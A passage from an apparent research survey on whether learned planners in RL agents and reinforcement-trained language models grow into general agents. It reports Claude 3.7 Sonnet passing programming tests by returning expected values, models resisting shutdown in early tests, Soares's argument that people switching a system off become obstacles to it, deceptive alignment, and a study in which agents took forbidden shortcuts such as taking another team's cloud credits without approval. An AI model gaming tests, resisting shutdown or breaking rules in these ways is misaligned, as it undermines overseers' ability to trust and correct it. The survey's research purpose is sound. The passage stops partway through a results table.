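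*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) used a less tidy game called ForageWorld. A simulated animal has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, and it sees only the small area around it. Its network has an ordinary memory with no grid layout. After training, the animal explored each new arena in widening loops and then returned by direct routes to places where it had found food. Performance was much worse when the network had no memory, and also when its memory was reduced from 512 units to 64.

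This looks like planning, and it matters that it appeared without a built-in map. However, the evidence comes from behaviour and from decoding the animal's past and future positions, without the kind of intervention that made the Sokoban case convincing. An animal that remembers where food was and heads for it may need no plan beyond a direction. In some of the experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its own position. Without this training it did worse in large arenas, so some of its navigation skill came from the extra training rather than from reward alone.

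The most recent check on the Sokoban work is Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The teams did best at probing and less well at interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

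It is a partial replication at best. Chung also worked on the original study, the question pointed the agents towards internal plans, and people had already shown that this type of network can plan. The AI models may also have been trained on the 2025 paper, although they would then probably have recalled its best-known finding, which they missed. A more useful test would give such agents many networks trained for ordinary jobs, where nobody yet knows whether the networks plan.

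## What an internal planner needs to become a general agent

The network that plays Sokoban plans well, but only within one game. To see what broader planning would take, suppose that the network that routes delivery vans has learned to plan its routes. Seven conditions stand between it and a general agent:

| Condition | The van planner without it |
|---|---|
| Tasks too varied for stored heuristics | Rules for familiar streets do nearly all the work, so better planning would hardly raise the score |
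| A world model not tied to one task | It can predict journey times but not what a customer will do about a late parcel |
| Goals that someone can set anew, or that apply in new settings | It can look only for short journeys |
| Memory and learning at run time | It drives into the same new roadworks every morning |
| Means of acting outside the task | Its plans can contain only turns |
| A horizon longer than the task | It gains nothing from anything that happens after the last delivery |
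| Survival of abilities that training does not reward | Any broader skill fades or never forms |

No theorem shows that these seven requirements are enough, and some are more necessary than others. A system that could pursue any goal for ten minutes and then forget it would already be general in an important sense. A long horizon and the ability to take outside actions mostly determine how far a general agent's plans can reach.

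The first evidence for variety came from Hubinger and colleagues' toy model and the urn experiments, in which more tasks favoured procedures that work things out at run time. Experiments on learned learners go further by testing what a network can pick up after its training has ended.

### Learning with fixed weights

In 2016 two groups used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and the trained networks could themselves learn from reward. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is named for its use of slow reinforcement learning to produce a fast kind inside the network. In training, the network attempts a randomly chosen task several times and is rewarded for its total score. It sees its last action and the reward that followed, and its memory lasts through all the attempts at one task but is reset before the next task. Different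 tasks need different behaviour, so the network can do well only by working out which task it is facing. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the network can learn to explore without being told to, because exploring early can improve its score on later attempts, which also count towards the total.

Both groups tested their networks on bandit problems. A player faces a row of slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and has a limited number of pulls to divide between trying machines and playing the best one so far. Mathematicians have designed good strategies for this, including the Gittins index, which is optimal in one version of the problem. Duan and colleagues compared the average winnings over 1,000 new problems:

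| Machines | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did about as well as the Gittins index until the problem became large. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy on the hardest problem, and it did as well as the strategy itself. So the network could implement a better way of learning that reinforcement learning had failed to find, which is an example of Hubinger and colleagues' reachability problem.

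In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 20,000 problems, each with two slot machines and 100 pulls, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new problems. It did better than two standard strategies but worse than the Gittins index. They also built a problem with 11 machines in which gathering information means giving up immediate reward. One of the first ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which machine pays 5. The player has five pulls. Trying the first ten machines in turn until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average, whereas pulling the eleventh first and then the good one four times earns 20.55. The trained network always pulled the eleventh first.

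The stored rule "start with number eleven" would be enough to produce this apparent planning, because the informative machine was the same one in every problem. A similar doubt applies to another of their experiments, which borrows a test that neuroscientists use to separate planning from habit. A player chooses A or B. Choice A leads to the left room three times in four and otherwise to the right room, and B does the reverse. One room gives rewards far more often than the other. Suppose the player chooses B, lands in the left room by luck and gets a reward. A player acting from habit would repeat B, while a planner would switch to A, which usually leads to the left room. The network switched, although its training was model-free. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. For example, the links between choices and rooms never changed, so the network could have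 learned "after a reward in the left room, choose A" without looking ahead.

In a more demanding experiment, the network saw two unfamiliar photographs and had to learn which one brought a reward. After a single try, it chose correctly for the rest of the episode, wherever the photographs appeared. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs performed this well.

The networks' way of learning was also specific to the problems they trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose payout probabilities added up to one, so pulling either gave information about both. These networks did worse than others on independent machines, and networks trained on independent machines did worse on linked ones. Like the fruit flies that evolved to learn about smells or colours, the networks had become better at learning one kind of thing. Researchers needed a much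 broader set of tasks to produce a broader learner.

### XLand and AdA

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that DeepMind trained in XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent's neural network receives the goal as an input, and the agent earns a point for every step on which the goal holds. The points are not an input, so the network has to infer from the scene whether the agent has met the goal.

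After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned at least some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, though this is a low bar. Stooke and colleagues describe much of its behaviour as general heuristics, such as moving objects around until the scene matches the goal, which work fairly well in many games and perfectly in few. Another half hour or so of training on a new task often improved the agent's results dramatically, while a network trained from scratch often learned nothing.

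Reinforcement learning on a varied but fixed mix of tasks failed, so the researchers had to keep changing the mix to suit what the network could currently do. This is another sign that training needs a path of small improvements as well as an incentive to follow it.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear, and the player may have to discover this by trying. The new version has more than 10^40 possible tasks. In training, the team's agent, AdA, got one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts. On hand-written held-out tasks, AdA experimented, found a solution, then refined it. With its weights fixed, it adapted within minutes, about as fast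 as practised human players.

The team attributes this to the range of tasks, a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, and a transformer memory that can look back over earlier steps. Plain recurrent networks, the kind that had managed the slot machines, could not adapt in this world. This is good evidence that memory is a separate requirement, since varied tasks did not make up for a poor memory.

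AdA is weaker evidence about planning. Its training algorithm includes a model that predicts rewards and actions four steps ahead, but AdA takes 7.5 steps a second, so these predictions cover only about half a second. If AdA plans over a whole attempt, its network learned to do so. AdA's experiments with objects look like tests of hypotheses, but trying the possible combinations in a fixed order could look much the same.

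AdA's generalisation was also limited to XLand. The held-out tasks had the same controls and physics as the training tasks, and their goals were built from the same kinds of relations. AdA's memory was reset for each new task, so it couldn't use what it had discovered in one task to help with the next, and its longest training episodes lasted four minutes. Most importantly, its developers wanted a system that could adapt to anything in XLand, so they deliberately supplied the variety, the settable goals and the memory. The result shows that these conditions can produce a broad learner, but it gives no reason to expect them to arise inside a tool built for one job.

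The 2026 survey still describes this line of research as leading to AdA. Developers who want breadth have since turned mostly to language models, which get it from pretraining on text rather than a designed space of tasks.

### Goals that carry over

In XLand, people choose the goal, but a planner that formed by accident has whatever goal training left in it. That goal may be meaningless in a new setting, as finding short routes would be in a chemistry laboratory.

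Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that capable systems will probably acquire goals that do carry over. They describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, which has one learned model that predicts the next state and another that predicts its reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and improves the sequences. If the reward model has learned to recognise certain outcomes, those are PlaNet's goals. A single network could have the same abilities without separate parts for them. Ngo and colleagues cite a car-racing experiment in which a network learned to predict the results of its actions even though its training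 was entirely model-free.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" focuses mainly on goals that apply over long times, at large scales or in unprecedented situations, and gives several reasons to expect networks to learn them. Networks that generalise well seem to do so by learning robust concepts, and a goal based on those concepts would generalise too. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. An unrestricted goal can also be simpler to represent than a restricted one, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Finally, developers may train systems directly on long, open-ended work such as scientific research.

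The French example shows that a behaviour can carry over to new inputs, but a system can follow instructions without planning towards any outcome. The argument from simplicity is better, and the Sokoban network partly supports it. The way the network links boxes to targets doesn't depend on the size of the board. Yet its plans fade on large boards, so a goal can apply in a new setting where the ability to pursue it fails.

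An agent can also stay skilful in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a game in which an agent collects keys to open boxes. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. A better world model would only have made it better at getting keys. More generally, meeting one of the listed conditions does not ensure that the others are met in a way the makers would like.

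Ngo and colleagues claim that planning towards goals will become much more common in networks, because it makes good use of limited data and developers will build networks capable of it. They take no firm position on how much the networks of their day planned this way.

### How heuristics might grow into a general planner

Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, tries to connect the conditions in a single story. It follows a network that learns to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Ruthenis calls the account highly speculative and its details "necessarily completely wrong in every way", but it is specific enough to compare with experiments:

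| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed heuristics | Jump when a projectile approaches | Common in trained networks |
| Adjusting heuristics in known ways | Test how high the character jumps on this level, then time every jump accordingly | The bandit networks do something similar |
| Adjusting them in ways nobody could list beforehand | The jump button now also fires a gun, so try it and keep what works | AdA's handling of hidden rules comes close |
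| Trying adjustments in a world model | Work out that jumping beside a fragile vase will now break it | Speculative |
| Building new concepts from a few basic ones | Treat "boss covered in poisoned spikes" as a single thing | Speculative |
| Translating the goal into the new concepts | A network that seeks pixelated coins enters a world without any | Speculative |
| Planning in a model of the present situation | Search for a series of moves that reaches the exit | Found in Sokoban, but without the stages before it |
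| Planning takes over from heuristics | The planner leads the system into situations where only planning works | Speculative, and the chess network Leela is a counterexample so far |

Ruthenis is more confident of two claims behind the story. The first is that a system in a large world cannot rely on any fixed set of rules. Nobody could predict a person by simulating every particle in the body, so an efficient system has to treat people, stars and governments as whole objects, each with its own rules. It might meet endless new kinds of object, so it needs a general ability to learn new rules. This is a good argument for the conditions about variety and world models, but it applies only to systems whose job ranges that widely, which a van planner's does not.

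The other claim is that a system able to do well in any unfamiliar setting needs its own measure of success, and that this measure amounts to a goal. The experiments suggest that the measure can come from outside the system. The bandit networks received a measure of their success as an input, and the XLand network received a description of its goal. The XLand network still had to recognise when it had succeeded, so it did represent a goal internally, but the goal changed each time.

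The order of the stages is doubtful too. In the story, a network first learns to retrain its own heuristics, then to do so in imagination, and only later to plan. The Sokoban network learned to plan without the earlier stages, starting with a step as simple as extending a path by one square. A narrow planner therefore doesn't need general learning first, though the story might still describe how such a planner becomes broad.

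The last stage, in which the planner takes over the system, matters most to anyone who hopes a planner will stay a minor part of a tool. Ruthenis expects this to happen through a feedback loop. Because planning handles novelty better than heuristics do, the planner steers the system towards novel situations, which makes planning more useful and leads training to give it more weight. But the loop requires training in which the system can choose to enter new situations and benefits from doing so. Leela's training offered little of that, and a general preference for safe moves often overrules its look-ahead. The urn networks, which met the same tasks repeatedly, sometimes replaced a general procedure with memorisation. A takeover is therefore plausible if the system keeps meeting new situations, but unlikely otherwise.

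Ruthenis also treats memory as one of the main ways agents differ. Long-term memory lets a system build new concepts on earlier ones, and working memory limits how complicated a world model it can use at any moment. On this view, a system that forgets everything after four minutes will be severely limited in settings very unlike its training, however well it learns within that time.

### Acting outside the task and planning past its end

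A planner can only choose among the outputs it has. One that outputs turns for a van can't plan to phone the council about roadworks, however intelligent it is. Text for people to read, by contrast, can lead to almost anything a person can do.

To use its effects on the outside world, a planner needs both the means to cause them and training that made them matter. Training could do this by showing the system the consequences of its outputs and scoring it higher when they turn out well. Gwern points out that Google Maps already affects traffic, since many drivers follow its directions and sometimes clog the roads it recommends, but it need not take that into account when it scores a route.

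Training also sets how far ahead a planner looks. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. Wang and colleagues used a γ of 0.8 in their problem with 11 machines, so a reward ten steps away would count for about a tenth. Rewards after the end of an episode count for nothing, so if every episode ends today, selection doesn't favour a planner that cares about next week. To look further ahead, a planner needs longer tasks, or a goal that happens to have no time limit and carries over in the way Ngo and colleagues describe.

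Developers want systems that can manage long tasks, and Nate Soares argues that systems with this ability will also tend to want things. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. By this definition, an ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in would. Long projects in the real world keep producing surprises, so a system can finish them only if it keeps returning to its target and finding ways round obstacles. Soares counts this behaviour as wanting, so he treats wanting and the ability to complete long tasks as nearly the same thing. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be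 the one the makers intended, and that people who try to switch such a system off are another obstacle to it.

Paul Christiano replied that a system may be very good at finding actions that lead to X and equally good at finding actions that lead to Y when someone asks for Y. Such a system overcomes obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants things, but a person can change what it wants by changing the request. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test for, and Christiano thought that Soares had moved from the first meaning of "want" to the second.

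A defender of Soares answered Christiano that reality is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan beforehand, so somebody must keep consulting the system as surprises arrive, and its reasoning then steers the project. Another commenter replied that each consultation could ask only for a good next action, in which case the system may have no lasting goal of its own. For instance, developers could train an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate how promising each hour of work looked. The AI might learn to produce work that the rater approves of without aiming at anything six months ahead.

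A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting, but listed ways the wanting might be harmless. A system could want even more to be honest and helpful. Its goal could take a form that never makes turning against people attractive. Or developers could keep people involved in the decisions and not build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

Soares is right that a long project needs something that holds on to the target, a point he calls almost tautological. For a tool, it matters where the target is stored. A system that gets its target from the request may be a very capable planner that can still be redirected, whereas one with the target in its weights will keep pursuing it after the request changes. Changing the request halfway through a long task could distinguish the two cases, but seeing the system finish the task would not.

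Researchers have begun to measure the components of long-horizon ability separately. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are precursors to this ability, and tests for them with simple generated tasks. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. This fits the idea that long tasks depend on coping with surprises. However, stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success. It also doesn't show whose target the system pursues.

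### Abilities that training does not reward

A tool's training scores its performance on one job. A broader ability that doesn't improve that score takes up capacity that something else could use, so it would probably fade. Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals often lost the ability to learn when their environment hardly ever changed. The bandit networks trained on linked machines did not have a general method they could use on independent ones. Drexler similarly argues that, in engineering, strong optimisation for a bounded task can *limit* a system, because it penalises spending resources on other ends.

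An unrewarded ability can survive if it comes from the same machinery as a rewarded one. No training board required the Sokoban network to plan along very long corridors, but it could manage longer ones after researchers strengthened some of its weights. The XLand network improved quickly with a little extra training, which suggests that it, too, had learned much that was useful beyond its training games. The abilities most likely to survive are therefore modest extensions of something the job needs. A van planner might well find its way round an unfamiliar city, but skill at persuading people would not help it in training or build on any ability it needed there.

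Deceptive alignment could also preserve a goal that training would otherwise remove, as Ngo and colleagues point out. But a system that behaves well only to avoid modification must already plan over a long horizon and have a model of its own situation, so deception can't explain how a narrow planner becomes a general agent.

### Whether developers would supply the conditions

If narrow training rarely meets the conditions, whether an internal planner becomes a general agent depends largely on whether developers meet them deliberately. Gwern argues that they will, because agents outcompete tools in the market and learn better.

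The economic argument starts with the delays people cause. If a person's checks take up half the time of a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

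A system can learn faster if it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Locating that point to within a thousandth of the line takes on the order of a thousand random examples, but only ten if the system picks each example to halve the remaining range. Similarly, a robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from, whereas an agent can repeat and improve its most promising attempt. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

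Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always decline to act, and can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. RL² illustrates why these conditions matter, because its network could carry out the Gittins strategy, but training it with reinforcement learning produced a worse one.

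Gwern also counts a very broad range of things as actions, including choosing which part of a picture to examine, how long to compute and which examples to train on. A system could do all of these and still have no way to act beyond its job. The argument about learning therefore strongly supports letting tools make decisions about their own computation and data, but only parts of it, such as the case for exploring the real world, favour a general agent.

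Drexler's 2019 report reaches the opposite conclusion about value. People want particular services, such as driving, translation or proofs, and no single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands requires a general ability to develop new services, but a collection of bounded services can provide that ability. The whole system would then be general without containing a general agent. Some of the services could be agents, so Drexler can accept that an agent drives better than a tool that only gives directions.

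Drexler also separates learning from doing the job. A thousand self-driving cars gather a thousand hours of experience in an hour. The maker can pool that experience, train an improved version centrally, test it and send it to every car. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to leave run-time learning out of many products, which would remove one of the conditions for generality.

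He also did not expect that training one network from start to finish would be the best way to get many skills. For example, a driving system will rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a component that has learned about children in playgrounds could supply the missing knowledge. He expected broad systems to combine such components, which engineers could test separately.

Even in 2019, Drexler thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and he warned that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. His readers have given further reasons to expect people to build such agents. A person who wants more money has a use for an agent that earns it without supervision, even if the economy might not need one. In a conflict, a single system that has information about the whole situation could also react faster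 than a collection of services that pass work to each other.

Looking back at the report in 2023, Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than well-organised services. He thought the services picture described AI well, since developers were adapting language models to particular roles. But he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, and a single language model could provide many of them. This weakened his argument that general agents would be much more complicated to build, though he did not think the point decisive. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to develop them.

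The concession reverses his 2019 picture of tools, in which general ability would come from combining narrow parts. Developers now start with a general model and narrow it down. A translation service built this way already contains a world model that covers far more than translation, and it can take new goals in plain words. It remains a tool largely because its developers give it little memory between jobs, few ways to act and only short tasks. They can change each of these without training a new model, and Gwern's economic argument is a reason to expect that customers will pay them to do it.

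## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement

A narrow planner like the van network learns to plan first and acquires breadth later, if at all, whereas a language model acquires breadth first. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it some knowledge of streets, contracts, chemistry and people's motives. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, such as a correct answer or a program that runs. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the variety and the broad world model that a general agent needs, and reinforcement learning trains the model to use them to achieve goals.

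The companies that build these models mostly want agents, so the models are weak evidence about whether agency appears in a tool when nobody intended it. They are better evidence about how far agency extends beyond the training tasks. A few experiments are closer to the case of a tool, because researchers rewarded a model only for right answers and left it to find a method.

### Learned from text or produced by reward

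Human writing is full of people who want things and work out how to get them. A model that predicts such writing well can continue a general's orders or a swindler's letter. According to alignment researchers' simulator account, the agency in such a text belongs to the character. The model produces whichever character fits the preceding text, and a different prompt can replace a scheming character with a virtuous one.

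Predicting text can also require modest planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented candidate words to end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. This is the same kind of evidence as the edited routes in Sokoban, although the plan covers only one line of verse. The experiment doesn't show whether the planning came from pretraining or later training, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had both. But planning would also help a model trained only to predict text, because the middle of a line is easier to predict once its last word is settled.

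The rival account is based on the delay between an action and its reward. Unlike a model that predicts recorded text, a model rewarded for repairing a program may make fifty choices before a test passes or fails, so training strengthens whatever helped the whole sequence succeed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports this account. It argues that AIs tend to become more driven, and more like agents, as developers train them to be more effective. One example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the general problem, though neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this. The example supports the claim that reward can produce unwanted behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that training makes AIs more driven, because returning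 an expected value takes no planning.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compared a pretrained model to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no goals of its own. He argued that the model is a general problem-solver that can serve the goals of any agent, human or artificial. In the comments, he estimated that about 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot is in the predictor, with fine-tuning and reinforcement as a light adapter on top. He said training on that scale is feasible only with recorded text, because a model could not take trillions of steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

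A commenter agreed that prediction mostly gives intelligence without agency, but added that people can very easily turn such a system into an agent and are under competitive pressure to do so. Barak did not dispute this. The two still disagreed about how much follows from the 99.9% share of computation, and the commenter seems right to doubt that much does. That share is some evidence of where a model's knowledge came from, but it does not measure what determines the model's behaviour, and a small adapter could determine most of that behaviour.

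### What a reward for right answers produced

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model, one that had only been pretrained, without the usual fine-tuning on human examples. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked the answer against the known solution or, for coding problems, ran the code on test cases. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in their proper places, so it did not favour any particular way of reasoning.

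For each question the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 answers. A_i replaces (R − b) in REINFORCE, with the group's average reward as the baseline. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an A_i of about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so this kind of reinforcement can build only on what the model already does occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand tries, the chance is 0.16%.

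Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. At one stage its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. In one example it stops partway through an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again.

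A chain of reasoning passes the working test for an agent-like part if it tries a substitution, works out where it leads and then replaces it with another. It uses the written text as its workspace, which is expected if a search can extend over many passes through a network. It is also tame in the way Google Maps is, because it evaluates steps only by whether they lead to the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is probably the nearest thing here to planning that emerged in a tool, since it answers a question and stops, and its training did not reward it for searching. However, its developers instructed it to reason before answering, and its pretraining text presumably included many worked solutions in which people check and correct themselves.

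The number of graded answers gives a rough estimate of how much the model could have learned from the reward. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the total is at most 0.7 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The model cannot have learned much mathematics from that, and Barak is right about where the knowledge comes from. But 0.7 megabytes is ample room for habits such as "check the answer before giving it" and "try something else if this fails", which distinguish a system that works towards a result from one that only continues a text.

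### Whether reinforcement adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. It is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and with a large k it estimates which problems a model can solve at all.

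Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
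| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a crossing of this kind across their benchmarks and model families. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its reinforced version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base models could have reached some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems in one set. For 24 of 25, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Some of its long solutions to competition problems also contained the kind of reflection that DeepSeek had credited to reinforcement.

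By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one could solve problems it could not solve before. In these experiments, models learned new methods from text, and reward mostly determined which methods they used.

Base models do not always catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both are given more attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a base model with 7 billion weights did overtake its trained version on AIME problems, but a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts. On logic puzzles that pretraining text probably covers less well, reinforcement learning widened the range of problems both sizes could solve. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that three models of 7 to 9 billion weights kept their gains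 as attempts increased, while a smaller model's lead shrank. However, that study stopped at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up at tens or hundreds, so it is weak evidence against their claim.

Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, though it often seems not to in small models doing mathematics. Yue and colleagues suspected that more training, or training in which a model acts on an environment over many turns, might change the result. Both are closer to how developers train agents, and results from models with 32 billion weights or fewer are a poor guide to the largest models.

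The difference between adding an ability and drawing one out matters less for an agent than it first appears. Someone with 256 attempts at a problem can keep the right one if they can recognise it, but an agent halfway through a long job usually gets one attempt at each step. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. So reinforcement could turn a system that almost never finishes a long job into one that usually does, just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do.

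### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined what the written reasoning consists of. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had both learned to reason through reinforcement, and from ordinary chat models. A separate language model then looked for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective and open disagreement. With length taken into account, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. In one chemistry problem the judging model made out five voices, including a sceptic who kept re-examining the assumptions. (The judge seems fairly reliable. When it estimated how many people were speaking in human debates with the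 names removed, its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers.)

DeepSeek-R1 is a difficult case for studying what reward produces, because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. This was meant to fix problems in the earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Some of the dialogue in R1's reasoning may therefore come from those examples rather than from reward. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, write that none of these models was trained to produce such inner debates, but that claim seems too strong for R1.

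Kim and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Nine tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one tenth for the format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common in the model's output, although neither was rewarded. At step 40, the output listed combinations mechanically. By step 120, it used "we" and included a complaint about having no luck again and a suggestion to try negative numbers.

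In another test, the researchers selected an internal feature in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The feature is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The model also checked its results more often when the feature was strengthened. This suggests a simpler explanation than a society of minds, namely that the model tends to check its work after expressing surprise and so catches mistakes.

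These voices should not be counted as separate agents inside the model, because they share the same weights and reward, and none of them keeps a goal of its own after the answer is produced. Kim and colleagues leave open whether to describe the result as a simulated group or as one mind imagining a group. In terms of the working test, the exchange adds evaluation, since the model proposes an approach in one line and criticises it as unproductive in the next.

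The number-puzzle experiment could also help settle part of the dispute over the roles of text and reward. The model had read a lot of conversation in pretraining but did not use it on arithmetic until a reward for right answers made it useful. Copies that the researchers first trained on example dialogues reached 38% accuracy by step 40, against 28% for copies first trained on monologues about the same problems. The model trained on neither eventually caught up. As with the learners in Avida, the starting point affects how easily a behaviour can be reached, and reward can produce an inner debate sooner if the model already tends to argue.

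### Shortcuts when the honest route is blocked

If reward produces agency, we might expect models trained by reinforcement to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for almost any purpose. Researchers reported that models often resisted being switched off in some early tests. Later analysis traced much of this resistance to ambiguous instructions, so the results depend heavily on the details of the test.

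Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Every model did every task three times under eight conditions. The shortcut turned up in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The reported totals and differences give these counts:

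| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid it, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a critical task | 4 |
| The same, with a critical task and existential wording | 3 |
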